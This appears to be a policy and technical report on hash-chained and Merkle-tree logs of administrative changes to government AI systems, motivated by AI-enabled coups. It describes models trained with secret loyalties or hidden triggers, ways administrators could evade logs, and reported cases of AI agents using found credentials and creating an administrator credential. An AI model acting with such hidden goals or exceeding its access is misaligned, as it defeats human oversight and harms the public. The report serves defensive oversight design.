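# Tamper-evident logs of administrative changes to government AI systems

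## How control of a government's AI could replace control of its staff

A tamper-evident log is a record in which outsiders can detect any later edit or deletion. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and governments could use them for their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The log would record each time someone with control over a system replaced the model, rewrote its standing instructions, expanded what it could access or appointed a new administrator. Parties outside the government's control would hold enough information to notice if an entry later vanished or changed. No government appears to run the whole scheme, so its chances have to be judged from the parts that already exist in web security and elsewhere.

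The reason to keep such a log is the risk of a coup. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. An AI system that does the work of officials, police or soldiers may not refuse, and whoever holds its administrative credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts used to reconfigure it) could redirect it without persuading anyone.

### Why a takeover has needed so many people

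Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, generals order battalions to occupy important buildings and announce over the radio that they have won. In an executive coup, which is roughly what happened in Venezuela, a sitting head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another, so it can be hard to say which day the old order ended.

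Military coups depend more on expectations than on firepower, according to Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which Davidson draws on. Few soldiers want to shoot their comrades and nearly all want to be on the winning side, so the plotter tries to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded. One tactic is to gather the senior commanders, tell them that they have all already agreed, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest never find out how many of them disagree. The plotter still depends on other people, if only on their silence, even after capturing the government's buildings. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread.

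Ordinary administration also depends on people who can refuse orders. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list reasons an American official might refuse an illegal order. Employment law protects people who decline to break the law, a later president's prosecutors may charge those who comply, and officials have their own morals. Some officials also expose abuses, and these legal scholars argue that the public would not have learned of the My Lai massacre or the abuses at Abu Ghraib if employees and officers had not spoken up.

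Refusal does not always stop the order. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, Richard Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the president, and the next official in line dismissed him anyway. But their departure turned the order into a public scandal overnight. (Commanders in South Korea did better in 2024, when they refused orders during a constitutional crisis.)

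### What changes when software does the work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a small group, or even one person, do without the staff they would otherwise need. Their most direct case is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. They imagine a popular president who puts AI systems throughout the executive branch, demands that they prioritize presidential directives, and allows only minimal checks for legality. The deployment goes ahead even though officials resign and the press protests. In their military version, nobody orders a coup in advance. Under pressure to keep up with a rival power, the army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and no one has settled which should take priority when the two conflict. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter would not need the whole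 force, because a loyal tenth of the machines could be enough if the rest defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might direct systems that already answer to him to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, until a compromised model reached the army or the civil service. Because a whole workforce can consist of copies, a few compromised models could affect much of its work. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

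The remaining danger is that leaders might keep the strongest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design while their opponents have only weaker ones.

Davidson and colleagues say that all of this assumes AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, and the arguments about loyalty also assume that governments have put AI into their core institutions. They thought it would be very difficult then to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. A year later, governments had only partly adopted AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption in the United States had sped up but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. O'Keefe and colleagues judged that AI had yet to transform the executive branch, though they thought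 systems that already exist or are in development could produce many of the risks they describe. Military use may be further along. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude played some part in the American raid on Venezuela and helped with targeting against Iran.

A more hopeful objection is that the AI might refuse too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it in training. According to a passage quoted at length in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", like a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. If the models that governments use reliably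 behaved this way, they would restore much of the reluctance lost when AI replaces staff.

A model's reluctance to carry out an order is stored in a file, which people with the right access can replace. A plotter whose soldier refuses an order, however, has to find another soldier, who may also refuse or tell others about the plot.

### What an administrator can alter

A model's weights file holds the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. Brookings' *Efficient government and safe innovation* puts the cost of slightly modifying a model at as little as a few dollars. Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning process could yield a model that acts against its original specification, and they call for more research on how to defend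 against this. Defence is difficult partly because technical staff fine-tune models all the time for ordinary reasons, so a malicious change would be one among many legitimate ones.

An administrator who cannot change a model's weights may still be able to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to choose which returns to audit. One added sentence telling the model to treat donors to a certain party as high risk would apply to every return from then on. No auditor would have to agree to it, and there would be no memo to leak. Without changing the model or the prompt, the same administrator could also give the system permission to read police files, or create a second administrator account to use later.

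An administrative change is any act by someone with control rights that alters an AI system itself, its instructions, what it may access, or who may alter it. The operator, the body that runs the system, is usually an agency or its contractor. Almost all the changes in a log would be routine, such as replacing a model because a better one came out or correcting a prompt because the old wording confused people.

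Turning a human bureaucracy against, say, a party's donors means instructing many people over weeks or months, and each of them then knows about it. An edit to a system prompt reaches every copy of the model at once, and only the person who typed it has to know. Secrecy used to be hard for a would-be usurper because the work itself created witnesses, but with AI, other people may not learn of the instruction unless a system is set up to record it.

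### A log of changes and a log of use

Most proposals for monitoring government AI focus on how it is used. Forethought wants American law to require comprehensive logging of the government's AI use and to designate the logs as federal records. It also wants suspicious AI behaviour flagged automatically to an oversight body like a congressional committee or the FISA courts, which review surveillance requests in secret. For the most powerful systems, Davidson and colleagues recommend that if outsiders cannot have the same access as a head of state, they should at least receive the logs and transcripts.

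Officials may not delete a federal record simply because it is awkward, and the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to exemptions. But the law firm Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that agencies including the Department of Housing and Urban Development acknowledged requests for records on the use of AI in federal rulemaking, made in June and July, and then failed to produce the records within the legal time limit. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 goes further, at least on paper. It opens every algorithm that automates an administrative decision to public records requests, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*.

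A log of use records what people asked the system and what it answered or did, while a log of changes records who altered the system, when, and what it was before and after. In the tax example, a log of use would contain many ordinary-looking risk scores, and an investigator would need an initial suspicion and statistical analysis to find the bias in them. The log of changes would show the new instruction itself, the account that entered it, and the time. A person could also realistically review every change, because a busy agency might generate millions of exchanges a day but only a handful of administrative changes a week.

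A log of changes is probably also easier to reconcile with confidentiality, because an entry recording that a model or prompt changed need not include any questions officials asked the system. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid an AI company to retain any data, which is one reason it thinks companies are badly placed to police what governments do.

A log of changes cannot catch abuse that requires no change. If a leader bought a system that was already obedient, an unlawful order to it counts as ordinary use and not as a change. The popular president in the scenario above deploys his AI in full public view, and a log would add little to what everyone had already learned from the resignations. The log helps most where a system began under lawful constraints and somebody wants to loosen them quietly. That person need not be planning a coup. In a December 2025 interview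 with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar drew attention to more gradual dynamics alongside deliberate power grabs. A dated record can reveal a gradual pattern, such as a series of small loosenings that were each defensible at the time.

### Who might make the change

The people who could misuse administrative control have rather different positions, and the log would trouble some of them much more than others.

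Logs of administrative changes are less effective against an incumbent leader. Presidents and ministers have others make the changes for them. They may have legal authority for a change, or a lawyer willing to say they do, and the agency that keeps the log may report to them. A log kept inside the government does little against such a leader unless people outside can also see it.

By contrast, even an internal log would be a serious obstacle to an agency insider who wants to hide changes from superiors and colleagues, provided the insider cannot edit it. Such an insider might be a security chief, or a systems administrator working for one, with valid credentials.

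A vendor's employee can compromise a model before the government receives it. Davidson and colleagues regard the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties, ahead of officials and foreign powers. If the compromise happened during training, the agency's log would show only a routine update from the usual supplier, which would give readers no cause for alarm. To catch this, the record would have to start at the vendor, with the training data and code.

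Intruders, perhaps from a foreign intelligence service, would use stolen credentials, so the log entry would name the official whose account they took. The entry would still be useful, because that official is the one person who could tell at a glance that it was false.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agency that lets an agent maintain its other systems has to give it credentials. The agent might follow a usurper's instructions, have a hidden loyalty, or pursue a goal that nobody intended. It could also alter a system and restore it within seconds, so a log that took daily snapshots would miss the change.

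### Making tampering show

One of the two cryptographic tools that make such a log possible is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one number among the billions in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Davidson and colleagues recommend hashing a model's weights immediately after training, storing the hash in several safe places, and checking regularly that the weights still match it.

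That check is valuable but narrow. It cannot reveal a loyalty that somebody trained into the model before taking the fingerprint. It covers only the weights, so it would miss the biased sentence in the tax agency's prompt unless the operator also hashed the prompt. Legitimate updates change the fingerprint too, so anyone interpreting a mismatch needs a log of the changes the operator authorised.

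A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can verify that the message came from a holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show who used the key or whether they acted freely, so it is still valid if a thief signs with a stolen key or the owner signs under threat.

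Together these tools can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that someone can still alter it but the alteration shows afterwards, as with the seal on a medicine bottle. This is weaker than tamper-proof, which would mean that nobody could alter the log at all. No operator can honestly promise that about files on its own computers, since someone there can always overwrite a disk. An operator who holds every copy of a log, together with the signing keys, can also rewrite the history and sign the new version, just as a pharmacist who makes the seals can open a bottle and reseal it. To detect such a rewrite, somebody other than the operator must have kept the old fingerprints.

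A log of administrative changes protects a government only if four things happen. The log must record the change, which an administrator may try to prevent. The entry must then survive, even if the people who run the log want it gone. Someone must read the entry and understand it in time to act. Finally, a court, a legislature or the agency's own staff must act on it. Forethought's view that takeovers typically need secrecy gives some reason to expect this last step to help, but only if the people who learn of the change still have the power to act.

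If the links were independent and each held four times in five, the whole chain would hold about two times in five. They are not independent, because the same person may be able to attack several of them. An intruder can usually only try to keep the change out of the log or damage the entry afterwards, but a head of state can order an administrator to bypass the log, dismiss the official who reads it, and ignore the court.

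## What a change record must contain

A log can expose only the changes it records. Suppose the tax agency from the earlier example logged every new model and every edit to the prompt. An administrator who wanted to bias the agency's audits could instead rewrite a document that the model consults. Because a malicious administrator can choose any kind of change that the log omits, the log has to cover nearly all of them.

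### Ways to redirect a deployed system

An administrator can replace the weights file with a different model or fine-tune the existing one. Either way, the live system loads a new file, and the log can record the hashes of the old and new files. The hashes show that the model changed but not by how much, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The entry therefore needs the results of running both models on the same test cases. If the administrator fine-tuned the model, the entry should also identify the training examples, which people can read.

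Many agencies never hold the model's weights. They send requests to a vendor's computers and know the model only by its name and version, and the vendor may keep patching it. Such an agency can log the version and the date, and repeat its tests regularly in case the vendor changes the model without changing its name.

An edit to the system prompt is much easier to judge because the prompt is in ordinary language. The log can store both versions in full, and a reader with no technical training can compare them. An unauthorised prompt edit changed the answers that xAI's chatbot Grok gave the public in May 2025. But if a prompt tells the model to follow "current regional guidance", a reader who cannot see that guidance will learn little about what the model was told to do.

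That guidance often reaches the model through retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the model's input. Rewriting a guidance note in the collection changes the answers but leaves the hashes of the model and the prompt unchanged. These edits are as easy to read as prompt edits, but there may be hundreds of them a week, many by staff who do not think of themselves as administrators.

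Tools are functions that a model can call, such as a search of police files or a bank transfer. An administrator can add a tool or loosen the limits on an existing one. As *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, a rule that lets an agent reach a payments service does not specify which payments it may make. An entry should therefore list the permitted recipients, amounts and types of record before and after the change. It should also include a hash of the tool's code, because a programmer can change what a tool does without renaming it.

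Large systems often run several models and use a routing rule to choose which one answers each request. An administrator could send all cases from one district to a model with a hidden loyalty, and every model would still match its logged hash. The rule is easy to read, but its effect depends on the model that receives the cases, so the reader also needs that model's log entry and test results.

Filters are checks, separate from the model, that block certain requests or answers. If the model itself would comply with a plotter's request, switching off a filter may be all the plotter needs to do. The entry should record which filter the administrator disabled or loosened, for which users and for how long, because ten minutes at night could be enough time to misuse the system.

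Other changes alter who controls the system. An administrator can create another administrator's account, issue a new signing key, cut the number of required approvals from two to one, or change which events the log collects. The system may behave the same that day, but these entries deserve the closest reading because they can give warning before any damage and agencies make few such changes. During a test at OpenAI in July 2026, a model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If someone switches logging off, the log's last entry should record that order.

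### One entry in full

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to screen applications for housing support, either passing them for payment or referring them to a fraud investigator. The model is prompted to refer anyone whose stated income differs from tax records by more than 20 per cent. In May the agency adds a sentence to the prompt, and this entry is added to the log.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
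| Number and time | 412; 14 May, 16:42 |
| System | Benefits screener, live in all offices |
| Kind of change | System prompt |
| Before | Hash 9c41…e07b, full text attached |
| After | Hash 27fa…b3d8, full text attached |
| Words added | "If the applicant has moved home in the past year, refer at 5 per cent." |
| Proposed by | J. Marsh, fraud policy unit |
| Approved by | L. Osei, head of operations |
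| Carried out by | Deployment agent, on Marsh's authority |
| Legal authority | Benefits Regulations, section 14 (power to check for fraud) |
| Tests run | 2,000 past applications; referrals rose from 120 to 189 |
| Rollback | Restore 9c41…e07b; the duty manager may order this; review due 14 June |

The attached test results show that 300 of the 2,000 applicants had moved in the past year. With the change, referrals among them rose from 24 to 93, while referrals among the other 1,700 stayed at 96. A reader can see whom the change affects from its wording, and how heavily it affects them from the tests. People who move often are disproportionately tenants, students and the recently evicted. A lawyer can ask whether a power to check for fraud also allows a stricter threshold for one group. A reader can also tell from the entry whom to ask about Marsh's reasons for the change, which the entry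 itself cannot show.

Suppose that Marsh had achieved the same effect by fine-tuning the model. The entry would contain two hashes and the rise from 120 referrals to 189, so a reader would know that the screener had become stricter but not towards whom. Only a breakdown by address history would reveal that, and Marsh would have strong reason not to run one. Someone other than the proposer should therefore choose the tests and breakdowns in advance, and keep some test cases secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Tests can still miss a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, which is how a secret loyalty might work.

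The legal authority field may be the most useful part of a government change record, though private companies could manage without it. Officials must either fill it in, making a dated claim that a court can check, or explain why they left it blank. The danger is that staff will paste the same section number into every entry.

### A prototype from January 2026

Researchers have already built part of such a record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that when an AI system causes harm, its owner often cannot establish which version was live or who approved it. The facts may be scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological record that covers the original training data, the choice of model, its adaptation, testing and release, and monitoring in use.

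They specify what to record at each stage. Most of the changes listed above belong to adaptation and release, where the record should cover prompts, retrieval, tools, filters and who can modify the system or roll it back. Their most useful idea for governments is to log human decisions as events alongside technical ones. An approval, a temporary waiver of a safeguard or a formal assurance (for example, that a data licence is in order) gets its own entry, with the responsible person, the reasons and any conditions. A technician who must switch off a faulty filter at 3 a.m. could log a waiver that expires at noon.

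One architecture for these logs has three layers. Small pieces of code called emitters, placed inside the existing software, send a structured message whenever something relevant happens. A store adds each message to the end of a file with a hash of the message and the previous hash, so a later edit breaks the sequence. Auditors use tools to verify the sequence and filter it, for instance to list everything that happened to one system between two dates. Every entry has the same core fields (time, system, actor, type of event, identifiers, details, hashes and an optional signature). Each sector can add its own rules, and a strict one could require an approval to appear before any release.

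Ojewale and colleagues also wrote an open-source Python library that implements part of this design. Adding a few lines to a standard training script makes it log the start of fine-tuning, the test results and the saved model. Another component logs requests to a live model as hashes, and a command-line program lets managers record approvals and waivers. A verifier replays the hashes and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

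This shows that the recording adds little technical overhead. Whether the records help anyone is untested, because nobody used the library in a real investigation. The researchers only sketch how it might have helped a bank whose chatbot gave unsuitable mortgage advice, and a health system whose note-writing assistant may have contributed to missed follow-ups. They call for field experiments on whether the existence of a log changes behaviour, the evidence that a scheme for deterring coups would need most. They caution that a log proves the order of events but not their causes.

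The prototype's design suits an organisation that wants to understand its own mistakes, but a government log has to withstand administrators who may want to falsify it. The prototype's approval command asks for the name of the person responsible, but its entries carry no signature to prove that this person agreed, so an administrator could easily name someone who did not.

### Naming the actor

A log normally records the account that acted, so investigators have to infer who was using it. If four technicians share an account called "admin", the log will show only "admin", and each of them can plausibly blame the other three. Giving each person a separate account fixes this. Where an emergency account is unavoidable, the agency should record who checked it out and when.

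AI agents make the problem worse, because the easiest way to let an agent maintain a system is to lend it an employee's login. Every later log then shows the agent's actions as the employee's, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* warns. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a frequent fault in current systems. An official could blame the agent for a change they ordered, or be blamed for one the agent made unprompted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an agent may serve several people without any record of who set each task, or that the organisation may never have linked the agent to an accountable owner.

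These works broadly agree that the agent should have its own identity, logged next to the person whose authority it used. The benefits entry does this with "Deployment agent, on Marsh's authority". *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would also tie the agent's identifier to its model version and configuration, since an agent with a new prompt may act differently under the same name. For the same reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to verify an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. If one agent hands work to another, signed authorisations let investigators trace the action back to a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that investigators can do this without deciding whether "the same" agent existed throughout.

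None of this would have identified the culprit in a case that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026. Conger, Swanson and Kang reported in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that OpenAI's agents had taken data from a Census Bureau website that summer, using login credentials they found online. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, OpenAI discovered this only later, while reviewing other hacks by its systems, and accepted that its agents should not have used the credentials. The harm seems to have been slight, since the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said that the information was available to anyone.

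The agents only read data, so they made no administrative change. But if the account had carried administrative rights and the agents had used them to make changes, a change log would have attributed those changes to the account's legitimate owner, as it would with any stolen credential. The episode was probably not isolated, since the trade publication MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's review listed the use of publicly exposed credentials and keys as a category of misbehaviour. Outsiders have even less evidence of who acted. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, had to infer from patterns in web requests whose agents were responsible, and could not confidently attribute some of the activity to OpenAI.

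Usable credentials are easy to find. The security vendor Truffle Security tested credentials it had found in public code, and 543,699 of them still worked in July 2026 (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). Half had been public for more than two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents use credentials that expire within minutes, which would be useless to anyone who found them a month later. They would do less against an intruder already inside the agency's network, who could use a new one immediately. Requiring two people to approve a change from separate accounts would force that intruder to compromise both accounts.

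Governments are still working out how to put such measures into practice. NIST, the American standards agency, took comments until April on a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One aim of the project is to trace an agent's action to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Until that is clearer, an entry should also record how the system identified each actor, so that a reader can give a password less weight than a physical security key.

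### How much to record

OpenAI's review also shows the problem with recording too much. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the review would take months. The company had a record of what its agents did, but the record was far too large for anyone to read in time.

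A log of administrative changes would be much smaller, though it could easily grow. Hundreds of edited guidance notes a week would make the few entries that matter hard to find. An agency that logged each short-lived credential as a new key might add thousands more entries a day.

It is safer to record nearly every change and organise the log well, because an investigator can filter out surplus entries later but cannot recover a change that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues recommend leaving out minor technical settings and keeping whatever materially shapes behaviour. That is sensible for a bank investigating a complaint, but riskier when the adversary is an administrator who knows which settings go unrecorded. One nightly entry could hold a single hash for all the documents edited that day, with the list attached. The agency could log the rule for issuing short-lived credentials rather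 than each credential.

The agency would need a rule, fixed in advance, for which entries a person must read immediately. These should include changes to administrators, keys and the log's own settings, and any change that disables a filter. The person proposing a change should not decide whether it is routine, because someone planning to misuse the system could mark every change that way.

Someone who read only the latest entry would miss a gradual loosening of restrictions over many small edits. The log should therefore let a reader reconstruct the complete prompt, permissions and list of administrators for any date, and compare this month's with last year's.

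## How an append-only log reveals deletions and rewrites

After a month of logging changes, the tax agency from the earlier example has eight entries in its log. The sixth records the addition of a sentence telling the model to treat one party's donors as high risk. The administrator who added that sentence wants to remove the entry. If the log is an ordinary file or database table, the administrator can delete it in a second, and the remaining seven entries will look complete.

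### A chain of hashes

The simplest defence makes every entry depend on all the entries before it. The logging software computes a link for each entry by joining the previous link to the new entry and hashing the result:

- link 1 = hash(starting value, entry 1)
- link 2 = hash(link 1, entry 2)
- and so on, up to link 8 = hash(link 7, entry 8)

Editing one word of entry 6 changes link 6, and therefore links 7 and 8, because each link is computed partly from the one before it. Deleting entry 6 also changes the later links, because entry 7 then follows entry 5. Link 8 is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on the content and order of every entry in the log.

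Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different logs cannot in practice end in the same link. If two different logs of equal length did, working backwards from that link would lead to a step where different inputs to the hash gave the same output, and nobody knows how to find two such inputs.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps this kind of chain for AI-assisted work, so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited an event, swapped two, deleted one or inserted a forged one, and the checking routine caught every change. Nakrani acknowledges that the design of a chain guarantees this result, so the trials only confirmed that the code was correct. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), and checking 100,000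 events took 1.2 seconds.

The forger in these trials alters an event but leaves the stored links as they were. A more careful forger would recompute every link from the altered entry onwards. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could do this to the entire chain, and leaves the remedy, publishing the latest link somewhere independent, to future work. By Nakrani's timings, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about four seconds, and the tax agency's chain has only eight. The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues also chains its entries, so it has the same weakness. The administrator could therefore rewrite entry 6 undetected unless somebody beyond the administrator's reach has kept a copy of link 8.

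The newest entry is the easiest to alter without detection. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a chain of 10,000 events at ten places. The check caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those to the last event, because no later entry was linked to it. An administrator hiding something he had just done would be altering that entry.

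### The same entries in a tree

To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, a reader needs a hash of every later entry, about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes.

The logging software hashes each entry separately. The tax agency's eight entries give eight hashes, here called A to H. The software joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process with the results until one value, the root, remains.

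```
                     root
               /              \
          ABCD                  EFGH
         /    \                /    \
       AB      CD            EF      GH
      /  \    /  \          /  \    /  \
     A    B  C    D        E    F  G    H
entry 1   2  3    4        5    6  7    8
```

AB is the hash of A and B joined end to end, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and the root is the hash of ABCD and EFGH. The root depends on every entry, as link 8 did in the chain.

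*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) also specifies that the log puts a byte of value 0 in front of an entry before hashing it, and a byte of value 1 in front of a pair. Without these prefixes, a dishonest operator could join E and F, present the resulting 64 bytes as a single entry, and get the hash EF. The same root would then fit two different lists of entries.

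Suppose a parliamentary auditor holds the agency's latest checkpoint, its signed statement that the log has eight entries and this root. She asks whether the log contains the change to the prompt. The agency sends her entry 6 and an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes E, GH and ABCD. She then checks the proof against the checkpoint herself.

| She computes | From |
|---|---|
| F | Entry 6, which she has read |
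| EF | E (supplied) and F |
| EFGH | EF and GH (supplied) |
| Root | ABCD (supplied) and EFGH |

If her result matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 6 was in the log when the agency signed. If the agency had sent her a version of the entry with one word changed, F, EF, EFGH and the root would all be different. The agency could not hide the change by altering the three hashes unless it found two inputs with the same hash.

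Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Eight entries need three hashes, a million need about 20 (640 bytes), and a billion need 30.

The tax agency hardly needs this saving. At five changes a week, its log would have 2,600 entries after ten years, and Nakrani's library could check a chain that long in about 30 milliseconds. The tree is more useful to a government because it lets the auditor verify entry 6 without seeing the other seven entries, some of which may be secret.

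### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof connects an entry to one particular root, and the root changes whenever the agency adds an entry. Someone who kept an earlier root therefore needs a consistency proof, which shows that the newer log still contains everything in the older one.

The auditor also kept the checkpoint that the agency issued when the log had four entries, with the root ABCD. To show that the eight-entry log extends it, the agency sends her one hash, EFGH. She hashes ABCD and EFGH together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and in their original order. If someone had altered entry 3 after that checkpoint, the left half of the tree would no longer produce ABCD, and the agency could not send any value that would give the new root when hashed with ABCD.

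The proof is this short because four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If her earlier checkpoint had covered three entries, its root would have been the hash of AB and C, and the agency would have to send four hashes: C, D, AB and EFGH. She would combine AB with C to rebuild the old root, then C with D to get CD, AB with CD to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH to get the new root. Because both roots are computed from AB and C, both versions of the log must begin with the same three entries. A consistency proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, by the formula Laurie and colleagues give.

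If the administrator now deletes entry 6, rebuilds the tree from the remaining seven and signs it, the auditor can detect the change once the log grows to nine entries. When she asks for a consistency proof from eight entries to nine, the agency cannot produce one. If she then obtains the nine entries, she can compute the root of the first eight and show anyone that it differs from the root the agency signed for the original eight.

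If her only checkpoint covered the first four entries, the administrator could remove entry 6 without her detecting it, because the left half of the rebuilt tree would still produce ABCD. An administrator can rewrite the record of any change made since an outsider's last checkpoint undetected, so an agency should send out a new checkpoint soon after each entry, or at least on a fixed schedule so that outsiders can notice a late one.

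She also cannot recover what the administrator removed. The root shows that an entry is missing, but nobody can work backwards from a hash to the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that in their own system, if the stored records disappear and no copy exists elsewhere, the published hash proves only that there was a log. Somebody outside the agency therefore needs a full copy of the entries as well as the checkpoints, unless secrecy rules it out.

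### From time-stamps to transparency logs

These methods began with the problem of dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to certify when a digital file was created or last changed. A trusted service could sign each file with the date, but a customer might bribe the service to use an earlier one. Haber and Stornetta designed procedures that keep documents private and make back-dating infeasible even if the service colludes. In one version, the service uses hashes to link each time-stamp to those before it, so it cannot later insert a back-dated one.

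According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), an article on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. The article also shows Haber in 2018 with a copy of the New York Times in which Surety had printed its current hash. A forger would have to change that page in every library that keeps the paper. A government agency could publish its latest root in the same way, as long as it does not control the newspaper.

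In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a different danger, an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. In their scheme, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and cannot use it to forge earlier entries. As Bindschaedler and colleagues explain, nothing can guarantee the truth of entries written after the intruder has full control. The scheme gives little protection against the machine's owner, since an owner who kept the starting key can derive all the later ones.

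*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design that places no trust in the log's keeper. Auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper to prove that particular events are still present and that the log agrees with what they saw before. To answer quickly, the keeper stores events in a history tree, a close relative of the tree above. In their conference slides, Crosby and Wallach report more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits a second. They also criticise commercial "write only" appliances because their security depends on the appliance working correctly.

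Their assumptions fit a government fairly well. They consider powerful insiders and suppose that nobody knows when the log's keeper will turn dishonest. An agency might similarly run its log honestly for years and then come under a usurper. However, they trust the people who submit events to the log, and in a log of administrative changes, the person submitting an entry may have something to hide.

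### Certificate Transparency

The most widely used log of this kind protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server's key belongs to the bank's address. If an authority is careless or hacked, it may issue a certificate for the bank's address to somebody else, who can then impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs where the bank can find the false one, though it does not prevent the authority from issuing it.

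Laurie and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Somebody submits a certificate to a log. This is usually the authority that issued it, but anyone may do so.
2. The log's server returns a signed timestamp, in which the operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay.
3. Within that time the operator must give the entry a position, recompute the root and sign a new checkpoint.
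4. Website owners, or companies working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates they did not request.
5. Anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the operator cannot supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke a promise.

Browsers can refuse a certificate that arrives without such timestamps, which gives the authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue.

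The promise lets a website start using a certificate before it appears in the log, and lets the operator add many entries before signing the next checkpoint. Until the certificate appears, it works but nobody can find it in the log, and the specification sets no upper limit on the delay. A government log has less need for promises, because an agency that makes a handful of changes a week can hold back each one until the entry is in the tree and the software has the inclusion proof. If the log allowed a day's delay, the tax agency's administrator could edit the prompt in the evening, let the model score returns overnight and restore the old wording before the entry appeared.

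Some smaller rules for certificate logs would also suit a government. Before a log opens, its operator must fix and announce its key, hash method and merge delay. The log must store the full series of certificates behind each entry, so that an authority cannot escape blame by submitting a fragment. When a log closes, the operator publishes a final checkpoint so that nobody can add entries afterwards undetected. An agency that moves to new logging software could do the same, and make the old log's final checkpoint the first entry of the new one. Otherwise, it could use a routine migration to discard old records. Certificate logs do not have to keep their entries in strict chronological order, but a log of administrative changes should, because readers need to tell whether an approval came before or after a change.

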